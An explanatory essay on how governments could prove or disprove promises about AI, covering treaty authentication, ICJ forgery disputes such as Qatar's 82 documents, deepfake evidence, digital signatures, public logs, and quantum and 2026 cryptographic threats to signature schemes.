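Ordinary treaty practice makes a denial like Moscow's difficult by spreading the evidence among people who would notice each other's changes.

Medieval clerks used the chirograph to make contracts harder to forge. They wrote the contract twice on one sheet of parchment, wrote a word such as *chirographum* between the copies, and cut through the word, often along a wavy line. Each party kept one half, so a forger had to match the cut and the severed letters on a half that someone else held. From 1195, English courts settling land disputes had a third copy written at the foot of the sheet and kept it, much as a treaty depositary does now.

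Most of the modern rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it as law.

### From the negotiating table to the archive

Negotiators first have to show that they may act for their governments. They do so with full powers, a document that names the person who may negotiate or sign. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exempts heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Other ministers generally need full powers, unless practice or the circumstances show that the states meant to do without them. An unauthorized signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. So someone who forged a deputy minister's signature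 on a treaty would also have to forge the deputy minister's full powers.

Next the negotiators fix the text, which lawyers call authentication. Article 10 lets them choose their own procedure. If they don't, they sign or initial the text. In talks between two countries, officials often initial every page, so anyone who swapped a page would have to copy both sets of initials. That is easy with a scanner and an image generator, but it is much harder to make the new page match the copy in the other capital.

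Two states usually sign two originals, each in both languages, and each state keeps one. Under article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the two language versions carry equal weight unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and lawyers presume that the terms mean the same in both. A forger who adds a clause therefore has to add it in both languages. But genuine versions can also differ. In the Treaty of Wuchale of 1889, the Amharic text allowed Ethiopia's emperor to use Italy as his go-between with other powers, while the Italian text obliged him to. A mismatch between versions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove forgery.

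Many treaties also need ratification, in which a state confirms its consent in a separate document, often after its legislature has approved the text. To fake ratification convincingly, a forger would have to invent a parliamentary vote, and the members of parliament would know it had never happened. Informal understandings on AI are not ratified, so they have no such witnesses.

A treaty with many parties usually has a depositary, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. Under article 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the depositary keeps any full powers (documents authorizing representatives to act for their states), checks whether signatures and ratifications are in proper form, and informs the states concerned about each one. If someone faked a state's ratification, that state would receive notice of it. An agreement between two states, such as one between Washington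 and Beijing, usually has no depositary, so each government relies on its own original to dispute the other's version.

A forger could try to change a treaty through the procedure for correcting errors. Under article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a depositary can propose a correction, set a deadline for objections and change the original if nobody objects. The corrected text replaces the defective one from the beginning unless the states decide otherwise, so a false correction would change what the parties had supposedly agreed all along. To succeed, the forger would need every signatory to ignore a letter describing the change. That would be almost impossible with fifty signatories, but less so with three whose foreign ministries are understaffed.

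Few of these safeguards depend on paper or handwriting being hard to imitate, so easy forgery does little damage to a formal treaty. The safeguards would work equally well for texts that governments sign electronically.

### What registration proves

Under article 102 of the UN Charter, members must register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The rule responds to the secret treaties of the First World War. The Covenant of the League of Nations went further and made a treaty binding only once the League had registered it. The Charter only bars parties from invoking an unregistered treaty before UN bodies, including the International Court of Justice. In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the Court held that an agreement registered late or never registered still binds its parties, so a government cannot disprove a promise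 on AI by showing that nobody registered it.

Registration does not prove that a text is genuine either. The International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025) reports that, according to Equatorial Guinea, Gabon produced a poor photocopy in 2003 of a convention that the two countries' presidents had supposedly signed in Bata in 1974. The convention recognised Gabon's ownership of a disputed island. Gabon sent copies to the UN in February 2004, and when officials found them illegible, it sent retyped texts. The Secretariat registered these on 2 March and published them in the UN's treaty series.

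Equatorial Guinea objected within days that it had "no knowledge whatsoever" of the convention. A senior UN lawyer replied that registration implied no judgment about the document and could not turn it into a treaty if it was not one already. That policy is reasonable, because a registry that ruled on every disputed text would be acting as a court. But a reader who finds a treaty in the UN's collection could easily assume somebody has checked it against an original.

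Gabon never found an original of the document, and blamed the climate and a shortage of trained archivists. DW reported that a lawyer for Equatorial Guinea called Gabon's evidence "a photocopy of a photocopy". The judges held that the lack of a text accepted by both sides does not prove that no treaty existed, and noted that the French foreign ministry's archives held copies attached to a letter of October 1974. Equatorial Guinea accepted that the presidents had met in Bata, and did not claim that the signatures were someone else's.

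The judges then assumed, without deciding, that the presidents had signed the text, but found that the two countries had never treated it as binding. Between 1979 and 2003 they negotiated over the same borders and islands without either side mentioning it, and nobody drew up the further protocols it called for. The International Court of Justice (2025) held by fourteen votes to one that the text was not a treaty with the force of law.

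Later conduct is hard to forge because it leaves minutes, letters and protests in at least two capitals over many years. In 1989 the Soviet deputies also cited later events as evidence of the secret protocol. A government that wants an AI promise to stay provable should therefore mention it often in its dealings with the other side. However, this evidence takes time to build up, so a promise made last month has hardly any.

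### Promises without a treaty

A spoken statement can be enough to bind a state. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen and that he hoped Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen told him in conversation that Norway would make none. Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931. In the Eastern Greenland case of 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because a foreign minister had given it on behalf of his government to another state's representative on a matter within his responsibilities.

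In 1974 France bound itself in law without negotiating an agreement. Its president and its foreign and defence ministers publicly announced that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that year's tests. Australia and New Zealand had already sued to end the tests. In the Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice held that a public declaration can bind a state if the state intends it to, even if no other government has accepted it or offered anything in return. The court added that it made no essential difference whether the declaration was spoken or written.

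Minutes of a meeting can also be an agreement. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes stating that Bahrain and Qatar could take their territorial dispute to the Court after the following May. Qatar did so. Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was making a legally binding commitment, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him make one.

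In 1994, the International Court of Justice rejected, by fifteen votes to one, the argument that signed minutes were not binding because the minister who signed them had meant only a political understanding. The minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, and he could not reinterpret them afterwards. Citing an earlier case, the judges noted that even a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its wording and the circumstances. The matching American and Chinese statements of September 2026 may therefore have legal force even though they are press releases, but their wording leaves a great deal open.

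The 1994 ruling makes genuine promises harder to evade, but it may also make states more tempted to falsely deny that a record is authentic. A minister who regrets signing can no longer plead that he privately meant something weaker. He can still argue about what the words mean, as Bahrain and Qatar did over whether the Arabic text let one of them sue alone. Otherwise, his simplest way out is to deny the record itself.

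### What a faked statement would have to survive

Because of these rulings, a fake recording of a minister could matter in law. A forged treaty has to withstand comparison with the records archived in several capitals. But if a few spoken sentences can bind a state, a forger might need only a voice clone and a plausible occasion for the minister to have spoken.

A court would still have good reasons not to rely on such a recording. In the Greenland case, Ihlen had written a minute of his own reply, and the Danish diplomat had reported it to Copenhagen in similar but not identical words, so the court did not have to rely on one side's account. The French statements were public, and officials repeated them over several months. A recording with no matching note in either government's files would have neither kind of support, and the state relying on it would have to prove that it was genuine.

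The speaker's authority also matters. In a 2006 case between Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice accepted that ministers other than the foreign minister may bind a state within their own fields, but it found a statement by Rwanda's justice minister too vague to count as a commitment. A clip of a finance minister promising to limit military AI would raise doubts about both his authority and his wording. Judges also interpret a unilateral statement narrowly if it would restrict a state's freedom of action.

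They also disregard failed offers. The 1994 judgment restated a 1927 rule that the Court cannot consider proposals made in direct negotiations that did not lead to an agreement. Even a genuine recording of a diplomat offering to cap the size of AI models would prove nothing in court if the talks collapsed. Without this rule, negotiators would be very reluctant to suggest a compromise.

Because of these safeguards, a forged clip is probably more dangerous on television than in court. But the safeguards can also defeat an honest claim. If two leaders make a real promise in private, nobody takes notes, and one side breaks it, the other may be unable to prove that the promise was made.

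### The 82 documents

After the Court took up the case between Qatar and Bahrain, it also led to a major dispute over forged records. Both countries claimed the Hawar Islands, which Britain had awarded to Bahrain in 1939. In September 1996 Qatar filed 81 documents from its ruler's archives to support its claims to the islands and to Zubarah, a district on the Qatari peninsula. They purported to show that Ottoman officials and neighbouring rulers had recognised Qatar's rights. Some also contained accusations that Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's government, had fabricated the evidence that won Bahrain the islands.

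Bahrain (1997) told the Court that all 81 documents were forgeries. Its researchers had spent almost nine months searching twelve archives in seven countries that should have held most of the originals or copies, and had found no trace of any. Bahrain had also shown the documents to historians without at first mentioning its suspicions, which was sensible because experts may favour the conclusion they know their client wants.

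The historians found mistakes that no real correspondent would have made. Five letters were to or from people who had died before the date on the letter. The supposed author of a letter dated 1937 was still alive, had been ten years old at the time, and denied writing it. Twelve papers named a "Vali of Hasa", the governor of an Ottoman province that never existed. Fourteen letters between high Ottoman officials were in Arabic when they should have been in Ottoman Turkish.

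The originals revealed even more than the copies. When Bahrain's document examiners laid two letters dated 1870 and 1873 side by side, the torn edges fitted together, and the writing on the backs joined up into a certificate promoting an official in an army telegraph office. A forger had apparently torn up the certificate to get old paper. Matching edges, which showed that both halves of a chirograph were genuine, here showed that letters supposedly written years apart came from the same piece of paper.

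Peter Tytell, one of the examiners, noticed boxed kits of sealing wax and small seals with flowery initials in a gift shop window in The Hague. He bought some, and the seals' impressions matched those on several of the papers, which were dated from the 1860s to the 1890s. The English manufacturer confirmed that it had designed the seals itself and that none had been on sale before late 1982.

Qatar at first treated the challenge as an attack on its good faith, and sent the Court replacement copies with new translations. Its eventual answer, Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998), also covered a map from a later filing, bringing the total to 82. Qatar explained that it had few old archives of its own and had acquired the papers between 1989 and 1993 from 15 sellers and donors. Before filing them, it had asked a German expert to test a sample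 from its wider collection, and he had found nothing wrong with the age of the paper and ink, though the torn certificate showed that old paper is weak evidence of authenticity.

Qatar then commissioned new experts, who contradicted one another. One pair declared all 75 documents they examined authentic and attributed them to 57 writers. Another pair found faults in 77 of 79. Qatar's Turkish historians thought the Ottoman papers were not official documents but might be drafts, translations or copies. A British research unit found most of the contents historically plausible. Qatar suggested that dealers might have added false seals to genuine papers to raise their price. This could explain the gift-shop seals, but hardly the letters between men who were already dead, and Bahrain's case remains far more convincing.

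| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 1996 | Qatar files 81 documents |
| 29 May 1997 | Bahrain asks to see the originals |
| 29 August 1997 | The first originals reach The Hague |
| 25 September 1997 | Bahrain tells the Court that all 81 are forged |
| 30 March 1998 | The Court orders Qatar to report on their authenticity |
| 30 September 1998 | Qatar gives up all 82 documents |
| 17 February 1999 | The Court records the withdrawal |

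Qatar said it withdrew the documents because its experts disagreed, and it later expressed regret for the inconvenience. It never accepted the word "forged", and the judges made no finding of forgery. The International Court of Justice's order *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1999) recorded Qatar's decision and barred both sides from relying on the documents in their next pleadings. In 2001 the Court awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain and Zubarah to Qatar.

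One judge thought that this was too lenient on Qatar. Fortier (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fortier*, complained that the final judgment merely narrated the exchange of letters, although the documents had "polluted" Qatar's whole case. Bahrain had appointed him, but his complaint was reasonable, because a state that abandons its forgeries in time avoids any ruling on how it came to file them. The Court's restraint did have a practical advantage, since Qatar could abandon the documents without admitting anything and the judges could turn to the dispute over the islands.

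Qatar still faced some consequences. Years later, a lawyer who had represented Bahrain against Qatar appeared against it again for the United Arab Emirates. According to Courthouse News, he reminded the judges of the 82 documents and accused Qatar of doing the same thing again. A state that brings forged evidence to court may find that opponents raise it in later cases.

### How judges would handle a deepfake

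A court faced with a fake recording of a promise about AI would probably begin as the judges did here, by asking the state that relied on it to explain where it came from. That state has to prove that its own evidence is authentic. A government that accuses another of deliberate fraud has a much heavier burden, because the Court requires conclusive proof of such a grave charge. Bahrain avoided this burden by saying that it was challenging the documents and not alleging that Qatar knew they were false. Equatorial Guinea was more cautious, casting doubt on the Bata text without formally challenging it.

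The other side also needs to examine the original. Bahrain waited three months for the first batch of originals, and its examiners had to study them through protective plastic. Qatar never found six of the originals. The nearest equivalent for a recording is the first file, preferably still on the device that made it, because a clip forwarded through a messaging app may have lost details that an examiner needs.

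Some of Bahrain's methods would not work on a deepfake, because a sound file has no torn edges or sealing wax. Searching other people's archives and asking the supposed speaker would still work. If the parties' experts cannot agree, judges may appoint their own, though Qatar's withdrawal made this unnecessary in 1999.

States can also take disputes to arbitration, in which the parties choose the people who decide. Companies use it against governments too, so a dispute about what an AI company promised a state could go to arbitration. According to Aceris Law's *Deepfakes in International Arbitration* (2026), there is no publicly reported international arbitration in which a party submitted a proven deepfake video. But tribunals have dealt with doubtful recordings. In *EDF v. Romania* (2009), where a company claimed that officials had asked it for a bribe, the tribunal refused to admit an audio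 tape and transcript because nobody had established that they were authentic.

The law firm's main proposal is that a party who calls a recording fake should have to give concrete reasons, such as inconsistent metadata, unexplained edits or gaps in the chain of custody, before the other side must authenticate it. Otherwise any losing party could claim a recording was a deepfake, force the tribunal to hire experts and delay the case for months. The firm also recommends checking hashes and reviewing disputed evidence before the hearing. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals adopt, let arbitrators decide what to admit but do not mention AI manipulation.

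Requiring a government to give concrete reasons for calling a clip fake is sensible, but it could trap a government that is telling the truth. A good fake may contain no visible edit, and a leaked clip may have no metadata to check, so the government might have only its word to offer. Tribunals could address this by accepting the lack of a known source as a concrete reason. If the party relying on the clip will not say who recorded it and where, that party should have to explain why the clip can be trusted.

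Courts have so far resisted empty claims of fakery. In a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights considered a photograph of a Russian soldier that placed his unit near the site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Russia pointed out that a second version lacked the number on a tank in the background, and listed other signs of "potential" fakery. The soldier had replaced the original on his social media profile with the edited version. The judges found that Russia's argument fell well short of proving fabrication, according to Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*.

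That account also reports that parties in court rarely claim that evidence is AI-generated. It suggests that judges publish guidelines on what should accompany a recording, such as its metadata, how it was found and who has held it since. It notes that stricter rules on admission could shut out genuine evidence from people who had no chance to document it properly. An official who secretly records a broken promise could easily be one of them.

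### When no court can hear the dispute

The United States and China are unlikely to let judges decide what they promised about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons and set up a commission instead, creating the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 after the SALT talks on limiting strategic weapons. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

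Such a commission gives officials who know the text a regular place to ask what a clause means or why the other side seems to be ignoring it, though it has no judge and cannot impose an answer. It can also produce new records that both sides accept. In 1978 the American and Soviet commissioners agreed on what counted as testing a missile "in an ABM mode", a phrase left undefined in the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences. A US–Chinese commission could similarly agree on what counts as an "AI incident".

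The method depends on both governments wanting it to work. American officials complained from 1983 about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The New START commission held no sessions after October 2021, and Russia called off the one planned for November 2022 shortly before it was due to start.

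Secrecy helps negotiators speak frankly, but it makes a commission vulnerable to forgery. The SALT commission could publish its proceedings only if both sides consented. If someone had leaked forged minutes, the government embarrassed by them would have needed its rival's consent to publish the real ones.

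## What can digital signatures and public logs prove, and for how long?

The legal methods for proving a treaty rely on originals in archives and on officials who remember what happened. With digital signatures, a foreign journalist could confirm in seconds that a file is the one two governments signed, without access to either archive. This works only if she knows both governments' public keys and nobody has stolen the matching private keys. In practice, problems with these two conditions are more common than flaws in the mathematics.

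### Signing one agreement

Suppose the United States and China decide to sign the terms of their incident channel. They first need a single file that contains the English version, the Chinese version and every annex. If they signed the versions separately, either state could later produce a different Chinese text and claim that it belonged with the English one. Plain text also leaves less room for hidden content than a PDF does. In 2021 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that a dishonest drafter could hide content in a PDF before the signing and reveal it afterwards. More than half of the PDF viewers they tested still showed the signature as valid.

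Each delegation then computes the file's hash on its own computer. SHA-256, a function in NIST's hash standard, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If the two delegations get the same 64 characters, they almost certainly have the same file.

Two different files can share a hash. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDFs with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A delegation that could do this could draft two agreements with the same hash, let the other side sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the second. Nobody has published a way to do this with SHA-256. The other side can also add a random number to the file just before signing, so that the hashes of any pair prepared in advance no longer match.

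Each government then signs the hash with a secret key, which should stay inside a tamper-resistant device that takes in a hash and puts out a signature. The other government checks the signature with its own software.

The state that signs first takes a risk. If the United States sends its signature and China then stalls, China holds a signed American promise and has given nothing in return. Delegates at a paper ceremony avoid this by exchanging folders across a table, but cryptographers have proved that two parties cannot guarantee an equally fair exchange online without a third party. The simplest remedy is a clause stating that the text binds neither state until both signatures appear in a public log.

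The signatures don't prove when the governments signed, because each government sets its own clock. An independent timestamping service can supply the date. It receives a hash of the file and the two signatures, adds the time, and signs the result without seeing the text. The service might lie, so rival governments would want two services in different countries, perhaps Switzerland and Singapore, and would accept a date only if both confirmed it.

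### How a public log works

The operator of a public log adds hashes to the end of a list and never removes any. The operator also computes a single number, called the root, from the whole list. To do this, the operator hashes the first entry together with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which leaves half as many hashes, then repeats the process until only one is left. Eight entries take three rounds. Changing any entry changes the root. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised this structure in the 1970s.

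A checker can confirm that an agreement is in the log without downloading the whole list. The checker starts with the agreement's hash, and the operator supplies the hash next to it. The checker combines the two into a new hash, asks for the hash next to that one, and continues to the top. If the final hash matches the published root, the agreement is in the log. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries takes 20 rounds, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log twice as large needs one more hash.

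A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can catch a deletion. A dishonest operator could instead keep two logs and show one to Washington and the other to Beijing. The two governments could discover this by comparing roots, or by requiring independent witnesses to sign every root they see. Printing hashes in a newspaper is another defence. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing a summary hash of its timestamps in the *New York Times* every week. To backdate a record to that year, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper held in libraries around the world.

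On its own, a log entry proves only that a file existed by a certain date. Anyone can submit the hash of a forged treaty, so signatures have to show who agreed to the text. The log becomes much more useful if the two governments also agree that no amendment or side letter counts unless it appears there with both signatures. A leaked "secret annex" with no entry would then have no force, whether forged or genuine, so two leaders who chose not to log a real side deal could not hold each other to it. Governments could still keep the text of a logged agreement secret, since the log holds only hashes, though proving that text later takes further steps.

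### Learning a rival's public key

If an intruder convinced Washington that his own public key was Beijing's, Washington would accept anything he signed as coming from Beijing. Web browsers guard against this by accepting certificates only from a list of trusted organisations, called certificate authorities, and the software that checks signed photographs does much the same.

The United States and China would be unlikely to trust each other's authorities. In 2015 Google found that an Egyptian company had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's websites, using powers granted by CNNIC, China's internet registry. Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates. China also has reasons for suspicion. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had promoted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested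 that the NSA had built in a secret way to predict the generator's output, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

But certificate authorities exist to introduce strangers, and the two foreign ministries already have embassies in each other's capitals. A public key isn't secret, so whoever delivers it only has to prevent anyone from swapping it. The governments could proceed as follows:

1. Each foreign ministry generates its keys on a device it trusts and prints the hash of the public key on a diplomatic note.
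2. Its ambassador delivers the note by hand. The other country's embassy collects a second copy directly from the ministry, so that an intruder would have to swap both.
3. Each ministry sends the other a random number it has just chosen, and the other signs it. This proves that the other ministry really holds the secret key.
4. Both governments sign a short protocol on paper. It lists the two public keys, the offices they belong to and the procedure for replacing them. The governments publish it and give a copy to a third state.

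People used to confirm a key by reading its hash to each other over the telephone and relying on a familiar voice. Voice clones have made that unsafe, so delivering keys by hand has become more important.

The first three steps would satisfy the two ministries. The fourth is for allies, courts and later governments, who would otherwise have to trust the ministries about which key belonged to whom. A government that regretted an agreement could falsely claim to them that the key was never its own. The paper protocol makes that claim difficult to sustain, though it also makes the digital signatures depend on handwritten ones. This is still worthwhile, because one carefully witnessed sheet of paper can support hundreds of later signatures.

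Ministries should replace their keys every few years. They can use the old key to sign the new one and confirm the change through an embassy. If a key is stolen, they would have to repeat the whole exchange of keys, because the thief could also sign a replacement.

The two governments also have to choose algorithms. China has its own national standards, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, instructs the State Department to encourage governments in "key countries" to adopt NIST's standards.

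If a government signs with a weak algorithm, others can forge its promises, and it can disown its real ones by claiming they were forged. Each side therefore has good reason to examine the other's algorithm as well as its own. One solution is for each government to sign twice, using one algorithm from each country's standards, and for the text to count only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both algorithms.

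### Signatures that already cross borders

Rival governments already check each other's digital signatures at airports. The chip in an electronic passport holds the owner's details and photograph, digitally signed by the country that issued it. Each country uses a national key to certify the keys that sign its passports. Countries exchange national keys through diplomatic channels, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a directory that distributes passport-signing keys and lists of national keys that members have checked. About a hundred states and other issuers belong to the directory, including the United States and China, while ICAO itself has 193 member states.

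An American border officer can confirm that Beijing issued a passport by checking its digital signature, without trusting Beijing about anything else. This is the closest precedent for a key exchange on AI. It is imperfect because both countries want to catch forged passports, whereas a government that regrets a promise would be glad if its signature failed verification.

Officials attach a certificate called an apostille to documents such as birth certificates and court judgments so that other countries will accept them. The Apostille Convention, which the Hague Conference on Private International Law oversees, has more than 125 parties. More than fifty of them have adopted electronic apostilles, online registers for checking apostilles, or both. An apostille confirms the signature and the capacity in which the person signed, so it covers authority, which an ordinary digital signature doesn't.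 The convention excludes documents that diplomats and consuls execute, so governments would need a new rule before they could use apostilles for diplomatic notes.

The European Union relies on digital files for its own laws. Since July 2013, the authentic edition of its Official Journal has been the electronic one, which carries an electronic seal (an organisation's digital signature). The journal serves 27 countries in 24 languages and includes the EU's treaties with other states. If a serious technical failure stops electronic publication, a printed edition can take its place.

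The United States also digitally signs official texts. The PDF of the June executive order carries the Government Publishing Office's attestation that nobody has altered it since the office released it. The president signed the order on 22 June, but the attestation dates from 5.23 am on 25 June, so it cannot prove whether the text changed in between.

In December 2013 the prime ministers of Estonia and Finland, Andrus Ansip and Jyrki Katainen, digitally signed a memorandum on developing online public services together. Estonian officials called it the first international agreement of its kind. The signing showed that the procedure works, but only between friendly neighbours that already shared EU rules on electronic signatures and had little reason to suspect each other of forgery.

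### Stolen keys and false excuses

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. The intruder could make DigiNotar's own machines sign whatever he wanted, so he did not need to copy its secret keys. The Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations in September, and a court declared the company bankrupt that month.

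DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, but the public learned of it only at the end of August, after an Iranian user noticed a warning in his browser. Google engineers then designed public logs for web certificates, so that website owners can see every certificate issued for their sites. In 2015 these logs exposed certificates for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without Google's permission.

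Foreign ministries could use the same defence. If an agreement counts only after it is entered in the log, someone who steals a ministry's signing key has to enter the forgery there, where the ministry will see a signature it never made. The ministry can also divide control of the key among five officials and require three of them to approve each signature.

A forger may not need to break into a system to get a signing key. In 2017 researchers found that the chips in many Estonian identity cards generated weak keys, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's secret key from its public one. Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards that November. It had issued the faulty cards since October 2014, so the flaw did not affect Ansip's 2013 signature.

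Because signing keys are sometimes stolen, a government can try to escape a promise by falsely claiming that its key was stolen. An agreement can make this harder by holding each government responsible for every signature made with its key until it reports the loss. The date in the log then shows whether a signature came before the report. A false claim would also cast doubt on everything else the government had signed with that key, including agreements it wanted to keep. Each government should therefore use the same key for many agreements. Using a separate key for each one would limit the damage from a real theft, but it would also let a government disown one agreement without casting doubt on the others.

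The rule could be harsh on a government that had failed to notice a theft, but a short period for objections would help. If each agreement took effect thirty days after it entered the log, a ministry that checked the log daily would have plenty of time to object to a forgery. A ministry that did not object during that period and claimed theft two years later would convince few people.

Checking software also cannot determine whether an official had the authority to make the promise. A state can address this by signing the official's full powers, the document that grants this authority, with the foreign minister's key and including them in the same file as the agreement. Anyone who opens the file can then see what the official was allowed to sign. A certificate can also limit a key's use, for example to technical annexes but not treaties.

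Cryptography cannot make an unclear text clear. Digital signatures on the White House's "by November" would have shown whether the words had been changed, but not what they meant. Negotiators have to settle the meaning with definitions and worked examples. For instance, they might attach descriptions of ten imaginary AI accidents and state which ones each side would have to report.

### How long the mathematics will hold

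To forge a signature in one of the common older systems, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem that takes ordinary computers far too long. For RSA, the problem is finding the factors of a very large number; for ECDSA, it is computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly. Nobody has announced a machine large enough, but the estimated size needed has fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to less than one million.

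Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Forgers have to wait for such a computer before they can fake a signature, but they will then be able to put any date they like on what they sign. The NSA (2026) called this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later" in an October notice. In 2040, someone might forge a secret AI agreement dated 2026, with signatures from both governments that pass every check. A government could also disown a genuine 2026 agreement by arguing that anybody could have forged its signature by 2040.

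The log protects against both. A forger who has broken the signature algorithm still cannot add an entry to the 2026 log if the roots from that year survive in newspapers and foreign archives. The forger would also have to break the hash function, and quantum computers are much less help with that. The best known quantum method reduces the work of finding a file with a given SHA-256 hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. An old signature therefore remains good evidence if a log entry shows that it predates the break, but not if it has no reliable date.

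In August 2024 NIST published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce longer signatures than ECDSA:

| Algorithm | What its security depends on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
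| ML-DSA-65 | Lattice problems | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

The extra length is a nuisance for websites, which send signatures billions of times a day. It makes no difference to a treaty.

The White House order requires federal agencies to use quantum-resistant cryptography in their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. National security systems follow a separate timetable. From 1 January 2027 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), new commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot by 2030.

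The later date for signatures makes sense for logins and software updates, which only have to be secure when someone checks them. It makes less sense for treaties, which may need to be verified years after they are signed. An agency could sign an agreement with ECDSA in 2031, meet its deadline, and find a few years later that the signature no longer proved anything. Governments should use the new algorithms for any AI agreement they sign now.

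### The discoveries of autumn 2026

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether any combination of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, so each added variable multiplies this minimum by a constant factor.

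The new algorithm does better. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*, leaving out a constant. The savings appear only in enormous puzzles. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then at 65,536 variables log *n* is 16, and both its square root and log log *n* are 4. The fours cancel, leaving a running time of 2 to the power of *n*, which is no faster than trying every combination.

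A forger could in theory turn the search for a file with a given SHA-256 hash into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have tens of thousands of variables, one for nearly every intermediate step of the hash computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson simplifies the new algorithm's running time to roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), where *n* is the number of variables (Aaronson (2026)). For 65,536 variables, that is about 2²³⁶⁰⁰. Guessing files would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so the new algorithm would not help the forger.

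RSA had never depended on the hypothesis either. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor numbers in less than exponential time, and engineers chose longer keys to compensate. The refutation also leaves open the larger question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. If P did equal NP, and the method for solving such problems were practical, no digital signature would be safe.

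The refutation removes one indirect reason for confidence in lattices, because researchers had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that some lattice problems must take exponential time to solve. Nobody has turned the new algorithm into an attack. Still, in 2026 an AI system overturned a conjecture that experts had relied on since 1999, and a government choosing a signature scheme for the next fifty years should allow for more results like this.

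Confusion about new cryptographic results spreads easily. On 24 November researchers posted a paper on a faster discrete logarithm algorithm, and 菅野's Japanese article *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* asks whether it had broken the ECDSA signature scheme. The algorithm runs in subexponential time, which describes how the work grows as keys get longer. That growth rate alone doesn't show how long it would take to forge a signature with the keys in use today.

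In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found unpublished flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users depend on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies named no algorithm, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They also moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

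This points towards RSA, elliptic curves or both, since those are the main systems that the new standards replace. SLH-DSA is one of the unaffected standards, so the hash functions it uses should be unaffected too. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed recent results from Anthropic and remained confident in its standards. Independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

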